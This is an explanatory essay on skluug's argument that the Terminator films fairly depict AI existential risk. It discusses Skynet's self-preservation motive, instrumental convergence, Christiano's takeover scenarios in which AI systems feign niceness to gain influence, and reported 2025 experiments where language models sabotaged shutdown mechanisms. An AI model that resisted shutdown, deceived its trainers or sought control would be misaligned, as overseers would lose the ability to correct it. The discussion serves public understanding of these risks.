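# Skluug's Argument That AI Risk Is Like "The Terminator"

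## What did skluug argue, and what was the argument a reply to?

*AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022) is an essay by the pseudonymous writer skluug on how to talk to the public about the risk that artificial intelligence might wipe out humanity. Journalists covering this risk often bring up the Terminator films, in which a military computer starts a nuclear war to exterminate mankind. People who work on the risk tend to reply that the films are misleading. Skluug argued that the films are roughly accurate about the risk and that advocates should say so.

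The essay appeared on the blog Infinite Clout on 8 March 2022. Skluug also posted it to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers. At the start, skluug says they believe the argument is "directionally correct" but that they have "zero relevant expertise". The lack of expertise matters less because much of the argument rests on film dialogue and published interviews that anyone can check. Skluug mentions in a forum comment that they rewatched the first two Terminator films to write the essay.

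### What happens in the films

Only *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) matter here. In the first, Skynet, an AI that runs the American military's defence network, launches a nuclear war because it has come to see all people as a threat. A few humans survive and fight back. Skynet then develops time travel and sends an android (Arnold Schwarzenegger) into the past to kill the resistance leader's mother before he is born, and the resistance sends a fighter back to protect her. In the sequel, Skynet sends a more advanced android to kill the leader, John Connor, as a boy, and the resistance sends a reprogrammed android of the original model to protect him. John and his mother Sarah decide that staying alive is not enough and set out to prevent Skynet's creation.

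In *The case for Terminator analogies*, a Slow Boring essay siding with skluug, the journalist Matthew Yglesias points out that the films spend most of their running time on the androids, while the part about AI, Skynet's decision to attack, happens offscreen. "Like Terminator" can therefore refer to a man-shaped robot with a shotgun or to a defence computer that turned on the people who built it. Much of the disagreement arises because one speaker means the robot and another means the computer.

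### Misalignment, and why a machine would not need to hate anyone

The danger skluug had in mind is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. It comes from misalignment, in which an AI system has goals that differ from those its makers or users intend. *Terminator 2* contains a small example, which skluug noticed on rewatching and could not fit into the essay. John Connor makes his android swear not to kill people, but this order leaves out most of what he wants, and the android keeps its word while immediately starting to maim people instead.

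Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was one of the first people to set out the worry. He explained it more fully in a conversation with the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, which MIRI published as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). His standard illustration is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. He worried that engineers do not know how to give an advanced AI a particular goal and have it keep that goal, so it ends up pursuing something more or less random and worthless, which the paperclips represent. He dismissed the version in which a manufacturer orders a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task) to make paperclips, calling it a Hollywood plot because it needs somebody to be stupid.

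Yudkowsky explained to Harris why such a machine would harm people by appealing to instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. An agent that wants to build giant diamonds, one that wants to put out all the stars and one that wants to keep them burning all have a use for energy and a reason not to waste it. They also have a reason to survive. Yudkowsky quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead", meaning that a sufficiently intelligent machine instructed only to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Lying can be a means to an end too. A conman may take no pleasure in other people's false beliefs but still create them because he wants money. On this account, an AI could deceive and resist people without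 having any feelings about them.

### The denials that skluug was answering

Later in the same conversation, Harris brought up the films because he wanted to "close the door" on what he called a cartoon fear, that AIs will become spontaneously malicious and that "armies of malicious robots" will attack us. Yudkowsky agreed, and said everyone on every side of the issue was by now annoyed with the journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article about it. He said nobody sensible was proposing that computer chips would break the laws of physics and acquire a desire to be unpleasant to humans, because "everything here is supposed to be cause and effect."

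Harris and Yudkowsky both rejected the idea that AI would become malicious out of nowhere, but Harris granted in passing that some possible path does lead to armies of hostile robots. Yudkowsky said he instead feared that a careless version of a powerful AI might take two years less to build than a safe one, and that no safe one would exist in time to defend anybody from it. That fear is about engineering and timing, and it leaves open how much the resulting disaster would look like the one in *The Terminator*.

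The exchange that prompted the essay came three years later, on the Vox podcast *The Weeds*, when Yglesias interviewed Kelsey Piper, a Vox staff writer. Piper took the danger seriously; the reading list for the episode, *An A.I. wrote this title* (2021), consists of her article "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity". Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2*, said how much he had loved the film as a child, and asked whether an AI that gets out of control and threatens humanity's existence was "for real". Skluug quotes her reply at length. She did not think that AI risk "looks much like Terminator". She also thought that science fiction had done the field some damage with its lone time traveller and its robots that come with guns and develop "a deep loathing for humanity". People who pictured AI risk that way, she thought, would naturally find the whole subject ridiculous.

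Piper's answer combines a claim about what the danger is like with a complaint that the films have hurt its reputation. Either could be right while the other is wrong, and much of skluug's essay separates the two. Skluug said Piper was only a convenient example of what seemed to be a consensus among the people who explain AI risk best.

Piper suggested Philip Morris, the cigarette company, as a better comparison than Skynet, and Vox advertised the episode by asking which of the two AI would be more like. The essay never mentions this comparison. skluug explained only in a follow-up post that the essay had been implicitly arguing against it. Without that context, the essay can look like an overreaction to one unguarded answer.

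The comparison to a cigarette company has some merit, presumably because a firm can do enormous harm in pursuit of profit while bearing its customers no ill will. That is close to Yudkowsky's conman and far from a robot with a grudge. Skluug objected in a later forum comment that the comparison is liable to confuse an audience about the most basic facts, "because Philip Morris didn't take over the world." Nobody fears that a tobacco firm will cause human extinction. Skluug preferred to have the advocate answer "Like Terminator?" with "Basically", which gives the listener the right sense of the problem's scale first and leaves corrections for later. If the listener then asks why we don't simply keep the nuclear launch codes away from AI, the advocate can explain that an AI could take over in many other ways.

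### The case in two premises

Skluug also wrote out an answer that Piper might have given Yglesias. It begins with "Yes", and Skluug makes an exception only for time travel: "Not the time travel stuff obviously, but the AI part 100%." In the rest of the answer, Skluug has Piper say that Skynet is what people concerned with AI risk are worried about, that it could really happen, and that hardly anyone is trying to prevent it.

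This answer rests on a short argument. People may eventually create artificial intelligence more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Skluug considered both claims at least obviously plausible, and thought they explained both why writers keep producing stories about rogue machines and why rogue machines are a serious concern. An advocate who begins by telling people to forget the films therefore dismisses something they already understand and makes them feel stupid for having understood it.

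The argument as stated stops short of extinction. A machine could be stronger than people and have different goals but still leave them alone. The argument needs a link between different goals and harm, and in Yudkowsky's account that link is instrumental convergence. Skluug knew that others thought this link essential but regarded the two steps without it as a "totally adequate high-level summary." That seems fair enough for getting a stranger to take the subject seriously, since both premises concern only what *may* happen and a risk can deserve attention long before anyone has proved it.

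The argument is brief, and its premises are general enough to fit almost any story about a machine that turns on its makers. They would support "AI risk is like *The Matrix*" just as well, so they cannot by themselves show that *The Terminator* is a good comparison. To show that, skluug had to look at what Skynet does and why, which takes up most of the middle of the essay.

The essay sorts objections to the comparison into "invalid" and "valid". It lists as invalid the objection that the films are about machines that hate us, which skluug rejects by citing the dialogue. It lists as valid the time travel, the near-absence of superintelligence from the films, the other kinds of AI catastrophe that researchers describe, and the fear of sounding crazy. On the third of these, skluug disputes a Vox article by Dylan Matthews that explicitly rejects the Terminator comparison. The labels are a little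 misleading, because skluug also rebuts or at least weakens the "valid" objections and concedes little more than the time travel.

### Resemblance, honesty and strategy

The first half of skluug's title, "AI risk is like Terminator," claims that Skynet is broadly what people worried about AI takeover fear. One can test this by comparing the films with what researchers have written. The second half, "Stop saying it's not," is advice, and skluug gave two reasons for it. The first is that denying the likeness in order to sound serious is dishonest, which depends on people's motives for denying it. The second is that accepting the likeness persuades people better than denying it, which only evidence about audiences can settle. The essay's main evidence is a remark by the philosopher Toby Ord that two asteroid films helped win support for defending the Earth against asteroids.

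One of these claims can be true while another is false. Even if Skynet is a fair picture of the danger, mentioning it might put off the engineers and officials whom advocates most need to reach, which would make the strategy claim false. And if someone takes "Terminator" to mean guns and time travel, they can sincerely deny the likeness, and are at worst mistaken about what the other person was asking.

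If Skynet is a poor picture of AI risk, the strategy claim could still hold, because the comparison might attract attention anyway, as misleading comparisons often do. The honesty claim could also hold, though less comfortably. An advocate who had never checked the films and disowned them only to look respectable would be right by luck, and there would still be something wrong with how they reached their conclusion. Skluug did not argue for that version of the honesty claim. In the essay, the duty to admit the likeness depends on the likeness being real.

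Honesty can also lose a speaker the audience. Skluug partly admitted this, calling the imagined reply to Yglesias "more honest and accurate" than Piper's but claiming not to know whether it was better "all things considered". A few paragraphs later, Skluug dropped the hesitation and called the advocates' reluctance to use the films "bad strategy".

Skluug had started with a question of strategy. In November 2021, four months before the essay, Nathan Young opened an EA Forum thread, *What are the bad EA memes?* (Young, 2021), to ask for phrases that the movement should stop using. He reluctantly put forward "AI risk", because he shared the concern but found that it "polls badly" among friends who care about effective charity, and he asked whether someone could make it sound less objectionable. Skluug replied that comparisons with *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* "should just be embraced (mostly)".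 According to skluug, a speaker with a far-out idea can either engineer the language until the idea sounds ordinary, or admit that it is kind of crazy and make clear that they know how it comes across. Skluug favoured admitting it, and offered "AI Apocalypse Prevention" as a name.

That comment doesn't mention Skynet's reasons for attacking or accuse anyone of dishonesty. It deals only with presentation, and it hedges with "mostly" and "more or less", which the essay's title does not. Other people in Young's thread were already worried about accuracy. One proposed talking about the proper testing of powerful new technologies. Buck replied that this was not a very good description of the concern and was reluctant to use it even if it polled better. Linch told Young that his question conflated inaccurate presentations of what people believe with "bad optics from accurate representations". In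 the essay, published the following March, skluug argued that the Terminator comparison is, in Linch's terms, an accurate representation that merely has bad optics.

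## Does Skynet resemble what AI safety researchers fear?

When Matthew Barnett criticised the use of analogies for AI risk, skluug replied that *The Terminator* was hardly an analogy and was closer to "a literal portrayal of the concern." Readers can check this strong claim against the films, starting with why Skynet attacks.

### Skynet's motive

In the first film, the resistance fighter Kyle Reese explains the war to Sarah Connor. The defence computers were new and powerful, and people trusted them to run everything. Then Skynet "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side", and decided on extermination in a microsecond.

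The reprogrammed android gives a fuller account in *Terminator 2*. Skynet takes over strategic defence in August 1997, learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware later that month. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it fires its missiles at Russia. John Connor asks why it would attack Russia, which is by then a friendly country. The android answers that Skynet knows the Russian counterattack will eliminate its enemies in America. Skynet apparently has nothing against the Russians and is using their missiles as a tool.

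Skluug concluded that the films explain Skynet's hostility "solely in terms of self-preservation, not hatred", and suspected that critics were thinking of *The Matrix*, whose AI villain makes an impassioned speech calling humanity a plague. Skluug is right about Skynet's motive, which neither Piper's "deep loathing" nor Harris's spontaneous malice describes.

In his Slow Boring essay, Yglesias noted that the two films give Skynet slightly different motives. In the first, Skynet concludes on its own that all humans are a threat, and Yglesias supposes that somebody had instructed it to eliminate threats. In the second, humans really are a threat, because they are trying to kill it. Yglesias found this version more sympathetic to the machine and explained its motive by saying that Skynet "can't achieve its goals if it's dead".

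The film never says what Skynet's goals are, and instrumental convergence explains self-preservation as a means to some other goal. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee resists being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

The first film hints at a goal for Skynet. Reese's phrase "the other side" implies that Skynet had the job of dealing with an enemy, although the explicit instruction to eliminate threats is Yglesias's inference. But no one in the first film tries to switch Skynet off. In the second film people do try, but there is no hint of a goal that Skynet would serve by staying on. The only explanation is the word "self-aware", which a viewer could easily take to mean that the machine woke up and wanted to live. Skluug thought this did little harm, since most people use "consciousness" loosely to mean something close to general intelligence.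 A commenter called technicalities replied that sudden consciousness was still the more natural reading.

Skluug's own example, the ship's computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a much clearer case than Skynet. When the crew discuss shutting HAL down, it judges that this would jeopardise the ship's mission, so it attacks them. Anyone teaching instrumental convergence from a film should probably choose *2001*. Skluug uses HAL only to show that critics can't dismiss all science fiction for getting machine motives wrong.

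The missing goal leaves Skynet open to an objection that mostly doesn't apply to HAL. A commenter raised it in *In considering runaway AGI scenarios, is Terminator all that inaccurate?*, a thread on the discussion site The Motte whose opening post endorsed skluug's essay. The commenter argued that everything from earthworms to humans recoils from danger because animals that didn't do so died out. Since nobody bred neural networks such as DALL-E or GPT-3 that way, the commenter saw no reason to assume that they would care about being unplugged. The commenter made an exception for AIs that emerge from some simulated contest for survival.

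This is a good objection to a machine that wants to live, as Skynet seems to in *Terminator 2*. It has less force against the researchers' argument that survival is useful to the machine whether or not the machine values it. The same commenter thought the real danger was an AI that turned us into paperclips while solving a problem we had set it. That AI would have an obvious reason to stop people from switching it off. In experiments in 2025, some language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish an assigned task, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. The rate depended heavily on how the researchers worded the instructions.

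### The android that promised not to kill

The android promises John Connor that it won't kill anyone, and it keeps the promise by maiming people instead. Skluug called this an example of the value specification problem, the difficulty of putting what one wants into an instruction. John mentions only killing, presumably because that is the harm on his mind, and the android treats everything he left out as permitted. This failure doesn't require instrumental convergence, because the android isn't resisting John or pursuing a project of its own.

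A longer list of forbidden acts would not obviously help. Yglesias quotes a criticism of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A machine that followed this law strictly would have to interfere constantly to prevent the slightest risks. If it followed the law loosely, the result would depend entirely on human judgment about when to apply it, and nobody knows how to write that judgment down.

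The scene makes the problem look easier to solve than many researchers think it is, because John can see the injured people and correct the order. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks developers can probably build systems that avoid killing people in any way a human reviewer would notice. He worries instead about failures where everything still looks fine to the reviewer.

### Time travel, superintelligence and robots

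Skluug's reply to the time-travel objection is hard to dispute. People who ask whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* are asking about the machines exterminating humanity, not about a computer sending a cyborg back in time to kill someone's mother.

A bigger difference is that Skynet doesn't act like a superintelligence. Reese calls it "a new order of intelligence", but the war that follows is a broadly fair fight, and the machines never do anything especially clever. Skluug pointed out that there would be no film if humans stood no chance. Skluug added that if this objection holds, AI risk should be described as "worse than Terminator", which does little to support the charge that the comparison is alarmist.

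The opening post of the Motte thread tries to explain how humans could have had a fair fight against Skynet. Skynet controlled only the American arsenal, used most of it on Russia, and then had to build robot factories without global supply chains. It may have kept no backups because a copy might not have shared its goals, in which case Skynet had its own alignment problem. This ingenious explanation makes the human victory less absurd, but it depends on Skynet acting hastily. The post concedes that a slower plot might have been more sensible, and an AI capable of waiting is a large part of what researchers fear.

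Skluug conceded the most about the robots. In a follow-up post, skluug said the essay's "most glaring hole" was its failure to discuss the prominence of killer robots. Commenters had complained that the films place the danger in android bodies rather than in the intelligence, and that they spend hours on humans winning physical fights that would probably never happen. Skluug agreed that saying "yes, like Terminator" will probably leave people picturing a humanoid robot trampling on skulls, when ideally they would picture researchers working on a technical problem.

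This hole in the comparison didn't bother skluug very much. Skluug argued that nobody would be comfortable letting things get as far as a war with robots, and that since no single route to an AI takeover is particularly likely, one might as well use a route that people can easily picture. The second reason may make the comparison useful, but it doesn't make it accurate. In forum comments, skluug gave a better defence, pointing out that in the film, nuclear war killed most of the people who died, and the robots came afterwards.

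### Two other ways for AI to go wrong

Skluug considered Skynet, apart from its lack of superintelligence, a fairly faithful picture of the scenario associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a single AI quickly becomes powerful enough to endanger humanity and has instrumental reasons to do so. Other researchers expect something different. Christiano, who posts as paulfchristiano, described two alternatives in *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano wrote that failure would probably not match the "stereotyped image" of a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators and rapidly gains a decisive advantage, while granting that very fast progress would bring events closer to this caricature.

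One of the two scenarios, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", contains no Skynet. Machine learning tries many strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so it favours goals that people can measure quickly. Reducing *reported* crime is easier than preventing crime, and raising someone's reported satisfaction is easier than helping them live a good life. Christiano imagines police systems that create a false sense of security by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints, and companies that profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while people notice these problems and fix the measures. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to understand and fix, and millions of them work against attempts at reform. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, because these systems optimise partly for the appearance of prosperity.

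In the other scenario, "going out with a bang", training happens to produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training, because doing well is a good way to gain influence. Developers who favour systems that seem nice will also reward influence-seekers that have learned to seem nice. These systems make themselves useful for as long as that helps them gain influence. Once society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together, their incentives change, and a war or a serious cyberattack could set off a cascade of failures. People could also lose control without bloodshed, and *What failure looks like* includes the case of military leaders who give an order and discover that nobody carries it out.

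This is a second answer to the point about earthworms. The Motte commenter assumed that only something like Darwinian competition would produce a machine that protects itself. Christiano argued that ordinary training is already a process of selection, and that it could favour influence-seeking without anyone intending it. He did not claim to know how often this would happen. Because training makes small changes to systems that already work, it might fix the intended goal in place before a system is sophisticated enough to scheme.

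Dylan Matthews based most of the Vox article "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." on these two scenarios. Skluug complained that the article misdescribed the film as a story in which humans build Skynet on purpose to slaughter people. Skluug also objected to how Matthews explained the word "influence". Matthews gave the examples of a startup founder who has to win over investors and a campaigner who has to win over members of Congress, and concluded that machine learning would produce programs extremely good at persuading people. On that reading, the bang is a breakdown of society followed by bad advice from persuasive machines, which is nothing like Skynet.

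Christiano had meant influence over resources in general, including armed force. The researcher Carl Shulman commented under Christiano's post that its phrasing systematically misled readers into thinking the scenarios involved no robot armies. Christiano agreed that Vox had made a mistake and that the word "influence" probably gave people the wrong idea, and said "controls the military" was a central example of what it was supposed to cover. Christiano also wrote that the second scenario "really is more like Terminator", which directly supports skluug's comparison. A commenter under skluug's essay, who appears from the wording to be the writer of the Vox article, admitted they hadn't seen *The Terminator* in a while and promised to be clearer about "influence" in future.

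Christiano conceded less than skluug's quotation from this exchange suggests. Shulman wanted people to understand that the story ends with AI in control of the means of force. Christiano accepted this, and thought a robot takeover would follow the quiet scenario fairly soon, perhaps within about a year. But he expected humans to lose control before any robot army could beat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a clean war. In his view, it would be too late by the time the armies appeared. He also thought the image of robots killing everyone leads people to seriously underestimate how hard alignment is. Skynet therefore resembles Christiano's fears most closely at the end of the story, and much less during the period when people could still have changed the outcome.

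### Do the films make the problem look too easy?

Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, made a similar point to skluug directly. Skluug had called it a "pretty insignificant objection" that the films understate the danger, because nobody is reassured to hear that AI would only bring humanity to the brink of extinction. Wiblin took the critics to mean instead that the films misrepresent what a real AI could do, in a way that "probably makes the problem seem far easier to solve", though he allowed that this might be the curse of knowledge on his part.

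Skluug replied by asking whether a rogue Philip Morris, Piper's preferred comparison, sounded any harder to stop than a rogue Skynet. It doesn't. This is a fair point about Piper's motives, but it doesn't address Wiblin's claim about the films.

The plot of *Terminator 2* mostly supports Wiblin. Skluug elsewhere defends the fictional company Cyberdyne against the charge of greed by mentioning that its head of research joins the heroes as soon as he hears what his work will lead to. Apart from some security guards, nobody tries to stop them from destroying the project. A viewer could reasonably conclude that preventing an AI catastrophe only takes persuading the lead researcher and blowing up his work. Yglesias called Sarah Connor's plan naive because rival militaries would continue the research whatever happened to one laboratory, and he liked the third film for showing that she had only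 delayed Skynet. However, Skluug's comparison rests on the first two films, and most people will have their ending in mind.

### How much of "AI risk" is this?

Anson Ho, commenting on the essay, objected to its use of the phrase "AI risk". Ho noted that the phrase also covers algorithmic bias, and would be very uncomfortable comparing that to *The Terminator*. Ho added that some possible catastrophes, such as AI-enabled mass surveillance, need not look like the films either. Skluug accepted this and said the essay should have made clear that it was only about existential risks from misalignment.

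Ho also doubted that the films could explain to a newcomer why anybody would build such a machine. *Terminator 2*, however, does offer an explanation, which is that people hand over control because earlier systems worked. The Air Force fits Cyberdyne's computers to its stealth bombers, the unmanned bombers fly with a perfect record, and Congress then funds Skynet. This is quite close to how Christiano expects AI systems to gain influence, although nothing in the film suggests that the bombers were only pretending to be reliable.

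Even among existential risks, skluug overstated how much of the field the comparison covers. The essay says that the combined views of Yudkowsky and Christiano represent the field fairly well. Someone who had surveyed researchers disagreed, and skluug withdrew the claim, admitting to having had "only a narrow segment of the field in mind". The survey was most likely the one reported in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021), since it asked about Bostrom's scenario and both of Christiano's by name. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives the surveyors' surnames as Carlier, Clarke and Schuett.

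In August 2020, 135 researchers in AI safety and governance were sent a survey, and 75 replied. They were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been responsible.

| Scenario | Median probability |
|---|---|
| One hostile AI rapidly becomes able to dominate the world | 10–12.5% |
| Christiano's "bang" | 10–12.5% |
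| Christiano's "whimper" | 10–12.5% |
| A war between humans that AI made possible or worse | 10–12.5% |
| Deliberate misuse of AI | 10–12.5% |
| Something else | 20% |

The scenario in the top row is the closest to Skynet, and the typical respondent gave it little more than a 10% chance. There is more support for a looser claim, that the feared scenarios resemble Skynet in that misaligned AI takes control of the future. This happens in all of the top three rows, and when Clarke and colleagues added up each person's answers for them, the median total was 50%. That is higher than the table suggests because medians don't add up the way probabilities do. But the top three rows include the whimper scenario, which resembles *The Terminator* only in its aftermath.

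These figures are uncertain. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and every scenario received an estimate of 70% or more from at least one respondent. The survey is also several years old, and Clarke noted in 2022 that the larger surveys of AI researchers don't cover scenarios in this detail. Still, 69% of the respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI since entering the field. Clarke and colleagues cautioned that this may only mean that respondents had come to expect some other catastrophe first.

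## Is it dishonest or unwise to deny the comparison?

Skluug thought Skynet was so close to the real concern that people who denied the likeness probably had reasons that had little to do with the film. Skluug guessed that advocates deny it because the public finds the plot of *The Terminator* silly or crazy, and they don't want the public to see AI risk the same way.

Skluug does not object to advocates reasoning this way about Schwarzenegger's one-liners. But they also disown the film's rogue AI, which skluug considers dishonest and likely to backfire.

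### The charge of dishonesty

Skluug called this reasoning "fundamentally dishonest", because people in a good-faith discussion should care mainly about whether their message is true, whatever its effect on the audience. Skluug then softened the charge a good deal, saying that nobody who reasons this way is "being intentionally deceptive", only "subject to motivated reasoning". Motivated reasoning differs from lying because the person sincerely believes that Skynet doesn't resemble what they fear, having come to believe it because it is convenient.

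Even the milder charge is a guess, which skluug introduced with the words "If I had to guess". Piper did complain about the field's reputation while denying the likeness, but a person can hold both opinions without one having caused the other. In a later comment, skluug attributed her preference for the Philip Morris comparison to not wanting "to sound science-fiction-y". This overlooks the simpler explanation that Piper thought the machines in the film hated people, which she more or less said.

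The forum commenters gave different reasons for denying the comparison. Andre agreed with all of skluug's points but still found it very helpful to say "AI Risk is not like Terminator" in order to make specific points about the film, including the objection to its robots. Mauricio openly worried about looking silly, which is much closer to the motive skluug had guessed.

Aryeh Englander, a mathematician and AI researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, said he had first watched *Terminator 2* only a few months earlier and was surprised that Skynet "didn't seem so far off from actual concerns". Until then he had known Skynet mainly through complaints from AI safety people, and he was embarrassed to have repeated many of them. Nothing in his account suggests that he feared ridicule. He seems to have trusted his colleagues about a film he hadn't seen, which is a bit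 careless but isn't the reasoning skluug described.

### Mauricio's reply

Mauricio accepted that people in a good-faith discussion should put truth first, but doubted that the rule applies as often as skluug thought. Many messages reach busy people who must quickly decide whether an idea is worth discussing in good faith. If the idea looks silly, they won't reach the arguments, and Mauricio pointed out that many machine learning engineers and technology policy people were already sceptical.

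Mauricio did not think this gave advocates permission to say false things. The films resemble the real concern in some ways and differ from it in others, so an advocate can truthfully stress the differences. Stuart Russell (2023) did this in written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee when he said that sentience was irrelevant and named *Terminator* among the films that suggest otherwise. His point was true, and a senator could accept it and still think that Skynet resembles the danger in other ways. Piper went further and denied the likeness as a whole.

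Mauricio also worried that listeners might conclude that advocates got the idea from a film, which does seem to happen. In *On presenting the case for AI risk*, Englander (2022) recalled hearing people dismiss Yudkowsky's arguments as fear-mongering "from nerds who read too much science fiction". That is a poor argument, since an idea can come from a film and still be right. But Englander found that he had usually lost the discussion by the time someone made it.

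Skluug conceded the point about honesty almost immediately, telling Mauricio that the paragraph was "a little too idealistic". In a follow-up post four days after the essay, Skluug explained that whether one thing is "like" another is "highly subjective", and that advocates often have to make their pitch before they can convey their full meaning in a patient discussion.

This concession weakens the essay's argument more than skluug admits in the follow-up. If likeness is so subjective, most people who deny it are giving an honest opinion. But the essay's claim that AI risk *is* like *The Terminator* is then a matter of opinion too, though the essay treated it as a plain fact that advocates were avoiding. Skluug never seems to have accepted this second consequence, and by 2024 was calling the likeness "incredibly obvious".

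The charge of dishonesty still holds against an advocate who privately thinks Skynet is a fair picture of the danger but publicly denies it. Mauricio would presumably agree, having said that communication shouldn't be false. But neither of them named anyone who had done this.

### Does denial put listeners off?

Skluug's practical objection is that denying the comparison doesn't work, whatever the advocate's motives. People find *The Terminator* silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it, and an advocate who fears the same outcome can't avoid sounding silly by disowning the film. The denial may even make matters worse, because the audience then hears that a machine might kill everyone, and wonders whether it has misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. As in Young's thread, skluug's advice was to admit that the idea sounds crazy and then "stick to your guns".

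Nate Soares made a similar argument in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), writing that people can often tell when a speaker is being "fishy". His example was SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the bill was vetoed, a friend who had helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for an attempt to protect established companies, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for an annual report. He admitted that the episode fit both views.

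He had somewhat better evidence from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a very blunt book he had written with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals, the kind of hard-headed audience Mauricio expected to lose. Five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it in private would not yet do so in public. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 added that bluntness might work in 2025 even if it hadn't worked in 2023.

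None of this shows that advocates should accept the Terminator comparison, because they can be blunt about extinction while disowning the film, as Yudkowsky was in his conversation with Harris. Soares mentions two interviews that bear more directly on the question. In a somewhat dismissive conversation with Elon Musk, Senator Ted Cruz asked how real the prospect of "killer robots annihilating humanity" was. Another interviewer asked J.D. Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, though "not like the ultimate Skynet scenario", and Vance treated it as a good question. Both interviews encouraged Soares. Mauricio might have replied that the more serious conversation was the one that began by setting Skynet aside, although two interviews are very little evidence.

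As a practical compromise, skluug proposed that the best answer depends on the audience, since some people will roll their eyes at "yes, like Terminator" while others will get bored and stop listening at "no, not like Terminator". Mauricio thought this was roughly right but that the two risks were not symmetrical. In Mauricio's view, engineers and policy staff are the people advocates most need, and they are also the most likely to roll their eyes, because their jobs select for practical interests. Mauricio thought the better answer for them was "heavily in the direction of" no, and that the essay's title was therefore too broad.

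*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes Leticia García Martínez's briefings of members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies for the advocacy group ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three of these lawmakers publicly backed a campaign that acknowledged a risk of extinction from AI, although people had told the group at the outset that lawmakers would never support such strong wording. These lawmakers had agreed to a meeting, so the proportion among all lawmakers would probably be lower. The result still suggests that talk of extinction doesn't by itself put policy audiences off.

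The way García Martínez presented the subject gives Mauricio more support. The briefings opened with a list of the Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads who had signed a statement on extinction risk, because a stranger who only asserts the risk has to prove it on the spot. García Martínez found that stories about an AI escaping containment can seem abrupt without some background, and sometimes had to explain that an AI needn't be conscious or evil to scheme. But lawmakers also wanted something they could remember and repeat to constituents. García Martínez often joked that one robot doing a backflip gives people a better gut feeling for what is coming than any polished pitch, which is close to skluug's reason for putting up with the film's robots.

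Policy audiences have also changed since Mauricio wrote. By April 2026, a US congressional subcommittee roundtable had taken "a turn toward the existential", according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). Its members also worried about chatbots handling government data and about AI-made pornography.

### The asteroid films

Skluug took Toby Ord's remark about asteroid films from an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Ord was explaining how astronomers won support for tracking dangerous asteroids. A comet struck Jupiter and left a mark about the size of the Earth, and then two films, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, made "quite a splash in the public consciousness".

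Skluug's quotation starts with the comet and omits Ord's preceding point that astronomers had already gone to Congress and won bipartisan support for a programme to find asteroids. Ord said the comet and the films then "helped to cement public interest". His chronology is a little loose, because he also said that the films coincided with getting the support. Either way, he described the films as strengthening a campaign already under way with politicians, and he didn't try to separate their effect from the comet's.

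Ord's interviewer Arden Koehler asked whether other existential risks could repeat this success, and Ord was "not that optimistic", partly because the astronomers "got a bit lucky" with the films and the comet. Skluug mentioned his doubt and answered that it was no reason for advocates to undermine themselves. That answer is reasonable but incomplete. Koehler also observed that AI already has films that make it look like an existential risk, and Ord agreed. *The Terminator* was nearly forty years old when skluug wrote, yet skluug complained in the conclusion that the problem was still among the most neglected in the world, so a famous film evidently isn't enough. Skluug could reply that advocates had never tried to use it.

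Robert Wiblin, the other interviewer, suggested a further difference. Anyone can see how an asteroid hitting the Earth would do damage, so a movement of asteroid deniers would have trouble getting started. An AI safety advocate who gets attention with a film still has to explain how a computer program would become a threat.

Another example from the same interview better supports Mauricio's position. Ord admitted to having "a little bit of trouble" taking supervolcanoes seriously, although he didn't doubt the science, and he partly blamed a name that sounded "a bit comic book". If that can happen to someone who has just written a book about existential risks, it can happen to a busy official. Wiblin, however, wondered whether supervolcanoes are less well known than asteroids because they make for a worse film.

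### Starting from "Basically"

Englander's experience of pitching AI risk supports skluug more directly. He commented on the essay that people who thought of *The Terminator* didn't usually find the risk any less plausible. Most had no trouble separating the time travel and humanoid robots from the core concern, especially if he pointed out the differences immediately. The film also made the danger feel "more viscerally real and scary" to people who might otherwise have taken it for an abstract thought experiment.

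Englander's listeners were mostly engineers, the people Mauricio expected to lose. But Englander began with the failures of present-day systems rather than the film. He described programs that find unwanted ways to meet their objectives, for example, and mentioned only at the end that more powerful systems could fail catastrophically. If he then offered the counterargument that nobody would be stupid enough to deploy such a system without safeguards, his listeners would say things like "I think I saw that movie already - it didn't end well". They were using the film to argue his side, while he took care to avoid "signaling science-fiction-geekiness".

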